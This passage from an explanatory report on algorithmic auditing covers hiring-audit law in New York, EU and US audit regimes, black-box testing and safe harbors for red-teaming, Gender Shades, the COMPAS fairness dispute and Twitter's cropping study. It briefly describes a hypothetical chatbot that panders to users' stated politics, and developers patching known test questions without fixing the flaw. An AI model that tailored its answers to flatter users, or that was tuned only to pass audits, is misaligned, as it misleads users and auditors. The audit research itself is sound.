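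The law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an applicant who suspects discrimination because of age, disability or pregnancy will learn nothing about it from the audit. Gerchick and colleagues, citing *Auditing Work*, say that industry lobbying contributed to this gap. Civil society groups also commented on the draft rules, so people outside the industry had some chance to influence the criteria. The audit itself uses applicants' data, but nobody has to ask applicants about their experiences.

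The notice to candidates must list the qualifications and characteristics that the software assesses. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. Candidates cannot sue under Local Law 144 if the employer ignores the law.

### Null compliance and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. With some additions from the employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

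These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses it. Two employers can use the same program and have different obligations if one gives the score more weight than any other criterion and the other says it does not. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

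The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

In the reports that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This differs from the 53% in *Auditing the Audits* partly because a single audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is low. Employers may also have published mainly their favourable results. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many programs on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, for unknown reasons.

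An employer could have a sound financial reason to hide a bad audit. The study puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and publishing the audit might give the plaintiff evidence.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law and relies on complaints to do so. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline,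 and 75% of them never reached the department.

Raji and colleagues found that complaints can help show where harm is occurring. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predicted how well the homes would do at their next inspection. But people have to know that something has gone wrong and be able to report it. Rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved, and those who did call the hotline might have got no result. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods are also less likely to complain to 311 services about street conditions, so an agency that waits for complaints may receive few from some of the people it most needs to protect.

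The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Audit duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights and elections, and the auditor checks whether they have met this and other duties. The criteria are therefore much broader than a New York impact ratio and much harder to quantify.

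The platform chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues criticised when the act was still a proposal. But Article 37 of the final act includes several of the safeguards they discuss. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the year before it, and must promise not to do so in the year after. They cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give them the data they need. It must also publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information.

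Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, doubt that these rules will be enough. They worry that traditional auditing firms will dominate the work and reduce it to standard procedures, and that subcontractors and tight timelines will weaken any more ambitious methods researchers develop.

Recital 90 of the act encourages platforms to engage with groups affected by the risks they are assessing, but a recital explains a law and does not create a duty. The recital also concerns the platform's internal assessment, so the auditor may hear about users' experiences only from the company under audit. Users can read the published report, and the act gives approved researchers a separate right to request data.

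The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, relies more on self-assessment. It classes hiring programs like those in New York as high-risk but lets their developers check their own compliance. For some other applications, an outside organisation called a notified body must examine the documentation.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. A company's own assessment is meant to establish that it complies with the rules, while researchers and civil society groups look for harms that the rules or the company may have missed. Yet the AI Act gives these groups no right to the models or data they need. A person rejected by a hiring program in Paris may therefore have even less information about it than one in New York, where the employer has to publish some figures, though New York requires only that the employer report the result, while the EU also sets requirements that the system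 has to meet.

### Audits of frontier models in the United States

US audits of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are only now getting started. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal safety controls and outside auditors or evaluators to test them. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the White House published the dates that the companies had since agreed to, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

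| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards, set by the company, that the controls have to meet |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) |

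The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to check, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor could reasonably object that the standards are too weak, but the company would already be its client.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualification rules, but the criticism fits the evidence from other industries.

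Some states have gone further. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the bills, describes the new laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and regulates auditors' access and the publication of results. California has ordered its Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards for auditors. The state is also creating a register of AI auditors and will prohibit anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia has so far only asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

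It is less obvious who should represent affected people in these audits than in an audit of hiring software, because a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could affect almost anyone, while a rejected applicant has a specific decision to question. None of the commitments with deadlines in the White House accord gives the public a say in the criteria or a right to see the findings, but Illinois will make some results public. California's working groups are the best opportunity for affected people to influence the criteria, if the agency invites them along with the developers and auditors.

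## Uncommissioned external audits by researchers, journalists and campaigners

Auditors without a contract choose their own questions and can publish without a client's permission, but they usually see no more of a system than a customer or visitor does. They can still have more effect than a hired auditor. HireVue paid ORCAA to audit its hiring software, but, as Birhane and colleagues note, the company announced changes only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. One of the changes was to stop analysing candidates' faces.

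### Testing a system from outside

In a matched test, auditors send a system pairs of inputs that are identical except for one attribute. The method adapts the old audit studies of landlords and employers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users and answers liberals and conservatives differently.

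Suppose the auditor lists 100 policies that liberals tend to favour and asks the chatbot whether each would work. The auditor asks each question twice, in separate conversations, once after saying "I'm a liberal" and once after saying "I'm a conservative". For 70 policies, the chatbot gives the same answer both times. For 27, it tells only the liberal that the policy would work, and for three, it tells only the conservative.

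Chatbots answer partly at random, so some pairs would differ even if the opening sentence had no effect. But those differences should then go either way about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. Thirty tosses split 27 to 3, or more unevenly, less than once in 100,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The two halves of each pair differed only in the user's stated politics, so the auditor can attribute the gap to that. The effect is 27 − 3, or 24 extra endorsements per 100 policies.

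This reasoning works only if nothing else changed. If the auditor sent all the liberal questions on Monday and all the conservative ones on Tuesday, and the company updated the model overnight, the update could explain the result. Résumé tests have a harder version of this problem, because a name that suggests an applicant's race may also suggest their age or class. The test also measures the effect of a sentence announcing the user's politics, which many real users never write.

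Social media feeds depend on what a user has done before, so auditors often test them with automated accounts that imitate users. Sandvig and colleagues called this a "sock puppet" audit. To test the effect of age, an auditor might set up two accounts with different ages and have them watch the same videos for the same length of time. The auditor also needs pairs of accounts with the same age, because feeds vary even when age and viewing are identical. If recommendations differ much more between accounts with different ages than between accounts with the same age, age is the likely cause. The audit shows what the platform would recommend to someone who behaved like the script, though perhaps no real person does. It does not measure how many teenagers have seen a particular video.

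Auditors can also collect what a system has already published. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, gathered data on Amazon's product rankings and trained a model to predict where a product would appear. This kind of study covers many real results, but the auditors don't control what varies. If a company's own products rank higher than others, the company may have favoured them, or they may have another advantage that the auditors did not record.

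Sometimes outsiders cannot query the product and have to test something related instead. To investigate Proctorio's software for monitoring students during exams, auditors tested OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. Their findings apply to Proctorio only as far as the company left OpenCV unchanged.

### What black-box access leaves undetermined

Most of these auditors have *black-box access*, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The 27–3 split is good evidence that the chatbot panders, but a 15–15 split would be much weaker evidence that it does not, because the auditor may have asked about the wrong policies.

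An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal workings, could also train a simple program to predict the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity. If the program failed, the model would probably not be representing the user's politics, and so could hardly tailor its answers to them. These techniques are still imperfect, but they can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is very hard to get from outputs alone.

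Black-box auditors also have trouble finding out why a system behaved as it did. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a chatbot refuses a request, the cause could be an input filter, the model itself or the user interface. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not help much, because a model's stated reasons often do not match the process that produced its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

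Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It does not require the company to reveal its code or training data, and it is relatively cheap because auditors can reuse the same test on competing products and after updates. They accept that an auditor cannot learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about confidentiality by arguing that auditors can see more of a system without taking any of it away. A company could let them run analyses remotely on a model they cannot copy, or invite them to work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors could be bound by confidentiality agreements much like those for staff, who may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them. Casper and colleagues concede that researchers are still working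 out how to make remote access both flexible and secure. As for cost, deeper access can save money, because an auditor with the developer's own code may avoid weeks of setting up tests.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they want to support. Outputs are enough to show that a hiring program scores two otherwise identical résumés differently, but not to certify that a model has no dangerous abilities, some of which may appear only after further training. Uninvited auditors can rarely choose their level of access, because all the safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe depend on a company or a law granting it.

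### Legal risks and protected research

Auditors can lose access to an AI system even when they only do black-box testing. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms of service prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A company could close the account of anyone who broke these terms. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

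In the United States, auditors could also face a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who tricks a chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt, but companies have already tried similar arguments. After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

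Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond by studying milder flaws or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations with people who went ahead with their research. The conversations did not include anyone who gave up on doing the research, so the effect may be larger than reported.

They propose that companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Researchers would have to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time made the company the only judge of good faith, which the proposal would not allow.

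The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or a company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would cover only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious user before anyone can review what the user did. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would also favour those with the right affiliations.

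The disclosure rules come from computer security, where a delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Ninety days of silence about a hiring program that discriminates is harder to justify, because applicants could use the information immediately and the program would keep rejecting people in the meantime.

Companies cannot promise immunity from criminal law either. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in some countries whatever the purpose, so researchers who test for them would need protection from governments. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but much AI auditing is not security research. In early 2024, safe harbors at AI companies were also limited to security research. OpenAI extended its own to some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal.

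### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Researchers who study social media used to get much of their data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how this became harder after Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Both companies had offered access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it.

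Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers studying systemic risks in the EU a legal right to data from very large platforms and search engines. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine, to the list of companies covered (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaches the act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

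There are two ways to apply. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, explains that researchers request public data directly from the company. For non-public data, they have to satisfy a national regulator, usually the Irish one because most of the platforms are established in Ireland. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, on how the system was working in mid-September 2026:

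| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts | How a platform profiles users or flags content |
| Where researchers apply | The company | A national regulator |
| Progress by mid-September 2026 | Few successful applications; companies disagree about what counts as public | No applications approved |

Applicants for non-public data have to explain why they need it, which is difficult when they don't know what the company holds. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial. Regulators may send an application back several times, and a researcher who wants to compare platforms has to apply separately for each one. Platforms have argued that researchers cannot be trusted with such sensitive data, but Weller pointed out that platforms regularly sell the same data to customers.

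Coimisiún na Meán also requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge, so a newspaper or campaign group would not normally qualify. Raji and colleagues criticised this restriction when the act was still a proposal. Article 40 also doesn't help anyone audit an ordinary résumé-scoring program, because the vendor is not a very large platform. Most uninvited auditors therefore still have to rely on test inputs, automated accounts and whatever they can collect themselves.

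### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall error rate would have hidden most of this difference.

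The audit named the three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Face++. In a follow-up, Actionable Auditing (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs on the same photographs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
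|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, while Amazon's error rate was close to where IBM and Face++ had started. This suggests that public embarrassment pushed companies to fix their products, but the comparison was not an experiment. There were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they might also have been improving, from a worse position. The named companies also knew which photographs the test used, and may have improved more on those than on other faces.

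The audit may also have influenced official testing. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST had regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After Gender Shades, NIST measured these differences and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

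But a company can reduce its system's error rate without answering larger objections. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised its system as 100% accurate for every demographic group, according to a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. It was then facing legal action over how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

### Which audits led to change

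Few audits have had as much effect as Gender Shades. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, some of them about auditing itself, and looked for consequences such as a redesigned product, a fine or a new policy. They found that these were uncommon, or at least unclear. Many studies only measured a problem. Among those that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of the abstracts contained some form of the word "bias", but only 14% contained "accountability".

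Birhane and colleagues compared this work with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Journalists had the strongest record. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, became a model for later audits. Work by ProPublica and The Markup also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich urban patients for liver transplants, and helped bring about a legal settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements.

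Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, an algorithm determined cuts in support for people with developmental disabilities, and the ACLU won an injunction against those cuts. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, helped to overturn an algorithm that set students' A-level grades and to stop the Home Office from using another to sort visa applications.

Successful auditors tended to name a particular system and say what its owner should do about it. A company can more easily ignore a finding that face recognition in general is biased than a finding that its own product fails on a third of darker-skinned women. Publicity also helped, especially when news outlets, activists or regulators took up the results. Many of the successful auditors worked for, or alongside, the people the system had harmed, and put as much effort into finding harms and campaigning as into measurement.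 They used interviews, leaked or official documents and public records requests as well as statistics.

The timing of an audit, and whether the auditor was internal or external, seemed to matter less. Internal auditors may fail to persuade managers, and external ones may lack the access or standing to be taken seriously.

These findings are plausible, but the comparison favours journalists and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for academic audits, well known or not, whereas outside academia they picked prominent organisations. They also left out general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some influential audits may have appeared. Academic work can take years to have an effect, and an audit's success is easier to judge when the auditors made a specific demand.

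Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that specific demands also have a drawback. An auditor who asks for equal error rates may get them and then find it harder to argue that nobody should use the product at all.

### Who chooses the hypotheses

An auditor can be independent of a company and still not know what its users have experienced. Someone has to decide in advance what to vary, collect or count, and in most of these audits that person is an expert. A test for political pandering will not reveal that a chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect. Gender Shades sorted people into men and women, so it could not measure how the programs classified people who are neither.

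Birhane and colleagues found that academic auditors rarely involved the people affected by a system. Even among the 15 studies that looked at the communities and institutions around a system, only six abstracts mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods, and two used the word "participatory". One study did hold workshops about child welfare algorithms with families and the staff who worked with them. Families can describe what it is like to be investigated because of a score, which an auditor could not learn by submitting test cases.

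Limited access narrows the range of hypotheses further. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps in getting into its researcher access programmes. Article 40 offers non-public data only to people with an academic or similar affiliation. Both arrangements favour people with professional connections, who may have little in common with those most at risk from a system.

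Journalists partly avoid this problem because many of their investigations begin with tips from the public, though reporters still choose which tips to pursue.

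## How one system can pass one audit and fail another

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and figures behind the news outlet's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, analysed the same data and rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The two disagreed mainly because they measured different things.

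Auditors can also reach different verdicts because they disagree about what counts as harm, as happened with Twitter's photo-cropping program. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients objected to a fraud-detection program before anyone had measured its bias, and would probably have objected whatever the measurements showed.

### Precision and the false positive rate

When a program flags a defendant as likely to reoffend, the judge needs to know how far to trust the flag. *Precision*, the share of flagged people who do reoffend, measures this. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to flag them anyway. This is the *false positive rate*, the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.

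precision = rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged

false positive rate = wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who does not reoffend

Deployers usually care more about precision, because they spend time or money on every flag. Decision subjects have more reason to care about the false positive rate. Both figures depend on the number of false positives, but precision is a share of all flagged cases, while the false positive rate is a share of all cases that should not be flagged. The same system can therefore pass an audit based on one and fail an audit based on the other.

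Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the two are related:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag.

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrongly flagged people. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

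Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

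An auditor who compares precision will pass this program because its flags are right 70% of the time in both groups, but one who compares false positive rates will fail it because people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

The developer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5% and keep the precision at 70%, but the program would then miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in that group. Alternatively, the developer could let the program wrongly flag 30% of the non-reoffenders in group B, as it does in group A. With the miss rate unchanged, precision in group B would fall to 37%, and a judge would have to trust a flag much less for someone from group B than for someone from group A. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

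### COMPAS

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Most people booked into the county's jail answer a questionnaire, from which COMPAS calculates a risk score between 1 and 10. ProPublica kept only the scores the county used before trial and matched them with criminal records to see whom the police arrested again within two years. It counted people as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

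| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among people the police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people the police arrested again, COMPAS had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, gender, earlier crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

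Northpointe argued that COMPAS satisfied "predictive parity", which means that its precision, the share of flags that are right, is about equal for each group. ProPublica's own figures are fairly close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova notes that other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, meaning that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

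Chouldechova used the formula to show that both sides could be right. With base rates of 51% and 39%, COMPAS could not have had equal precision, false positive rates and miss rates for both groups at once. Even if COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. The actual white rate was even lower because COMPAS missed nearly half of the white defendants whom the police later arrested.

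There is a good argument for Northpointe's measure. A court that wanted equal false positive rates might have to use a different cut-off for each race. It would then treat two defendants with the same estimated risk differently, which many people would also call unfair.

But precision doesn't show which group the mistakes affect most. Chouldechova works out what happens when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Suppose it adds 30 days in jail. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants would serve the extra time, so the Black defendants would serve about six more days on average. If the label led instead to a place on a support programme, the same error rates would give more of that help to Black defendants. An auditor therefore needs to know what a court does with the score before deciding how much a false positive matters.

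Both sides also relied on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. This especially weakens Northpointe's defence, because an unjustified arrest would count as a correct prediction and raise the program's precision. ProPublica quotes researchers who suggested, in discussing another risk score, that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

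Hamilton (2019) includes the choice of which error to count among the discursive strategies in the dispute. Each side's choice did suit its case. But ProPublica published the precision figures alongside the error rates, so readers could see both the result that favoured the company and the one that did not. An auditor who published only one of these measures could have passed or failed the system without stating anything false.

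### Twitter's image cropping

Northpointe and ProPublica at least agreed on what a wrong prediction was, but when users complained about how Twitter cropped their photographs, it was less clear what a correct crop would have been.

In 2018, Twitter started using a new program to crop photographs, partly so that more posts would fit on a screen. The program had learned from recordings of eye movements to estimate *saliency*, meaning how likely people were to look at each part of a picture. It cropped each picture around the point with the highest score. If a photograph showed two people too far apart to fit in the crop, the scores determined which one it kept.

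Twitter had tested the program for bias before launch, and described the test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Staff combined two faces from different groups in one image and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women, running 200 trials for each comparison. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a result of 56% for one group would still have been consistent with an even split.

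In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image-cropping program had favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) describes how other users spent the weekend testing it on people of different races, genders and ages. The preview of one picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed only McConnell. According to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020), Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do.

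The users' examples showed that the program could crop out a Black person, but not how often it did so. One user pointed this out at the time. Another ran a more careful experiment of 92 trials, using photographs from a standard research collection, and found that the program favoured Black faces. The photographs had plain white backgrounds, which may explain the result, since darker skin contrasts more with white.

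Twitter then carried out a much larger study. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) paired photographs of celebrities at random, 10,000 times for each combination of groups. The main results, which Twitter published in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), confirmed only some of the complaints.

| What users reported | What the study found |
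|---|---|
| The program favours white people over Black people | It chose the white person in 54% of pairs |
| It favours men over women | It chose the woman in 58% of pairs |
| It crops to women's bodies instead of their faces | It cropped away from the head in about 3 of 100 photographs, for women and men alike |

The racial gap was small enough for the earlier test to have missed it. If the true split was 54 to 46, a test with 200 trials would have detected it only about one time in five. Twitter could have found this bias before launch by running the same test with more trials. The gap was also larger for some pairings than it was overall. The program chose white women over Black women in 57% of pairs and white women over Black men in more than 63%, but white men over Black men in only 52%.

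The result for race depended on how the researchers presented the faces. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Yee and colleagues suspect that the program responded to contrast, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds. They consider this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

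The study's margin of error was one percentage point, but this covers only random variation in which pairs were drawn from this collection. The collection had just 213 photographs of white women, and most of the people in the source were celebrities from the United States and other Western countries. The figures might differ for photographs that ordinary users post.

### Harms that equal treatment would not remove

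Yee and colleagues argue that the program could have chosen every group exactly half the time and still have caused *representational harm*, which occurs when a depiction reinforces the lower standing of a group. Suppose a photograph shows two people, one with darker skin than the other, and the program crops one of them out. The crop means something different if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals. The program could therefore choose both groups equally often and still make the more hurtful choice in each picture.

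The crops of women's bodies show the same difficulty. The program rarely cropped away from the head, and when it did, the cause was usually a number on a sports shirt or a badge, for men as well as women. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the program had no tendency to focus on women's bodies. But someone scrolling past the picture sees a woman without a head and doesn't know that a shirt number caused the crop. Yee and colleagues think the picture may still do harm, given how often people have treated women as sexual objects. They also tested only 100 celebrity photographs of each gender, so they could easily have missed a problem with the kinds of pictures that had prompted the complaints.

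They found another problem in how the program turned scores into crops. It always used the highest-scoring point, so it chose the same face every time, even if that face scored only slightly higher than another. Everyone who posted the same photograph got the same crop, which millions of people could see if the photograph was popular. If the program had instead chosen between the faces at random, in proportion to their scores, people would have seen both, but users would not have known how a picture would be cropped when they posted it.

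Users also complained that they could not choose how their pictures appeared. Comparing groups cannot measure this problem, because a program that takes the choice away from everyone treats all groups equally. Yee and colleagues recommended replacing the automatic crop, and by May 2021 Twitter was showing photographs of standard shapes in full to all users of its mobile app. The company concluded that how to crop an image was "a decision best made by people".

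### The bias bounty

Although Twitter was already phasing out the program, it invited outsiders to look for more harms. The rules appear in *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). For one week from July 30, anyone who registered with HackerOne, a platform that runs contests for finding security flaws, could use the model and its code to argue that it caused harm. Four judges helped review the entries, and Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the prizes totaled $7,000.

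The winning entrant showed that the program tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely chose people with white hair from a group, and also studied group photographs that included people with disabilities. The third-place entrant examined memes and found that the program favoured English over Arabic script. Another prizewinner showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter acknowledged that entrants had identified possible effects on groups that its own study had not covered, including veterans and religious groups.

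Yee and colleagues had compared Black and white people, and men and women. More trials would not have revealed a problem with Arabic script, because their test included none. Someone had to think of memes in Arabic to look for it. Twitter added that some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

The contest was still an audit that Twitter controlled, because the company chose the system, wrote the scoring rules and picked the judges. Entrants earned points for finding harms, so their entries show which problems exist but little about how common they are on the platform. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, found the contest interesting but thought it mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. Twitter could decide whether to open this program to inspection, and users could not make it open any others.

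### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Twitter could drop its cropping program without much loss, but Amsterdam had a harder decision with Smart Check, a program it developed to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review and its reporting partners, describes the project from its start in 2019. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better than the Dutch authorities who had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The national government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

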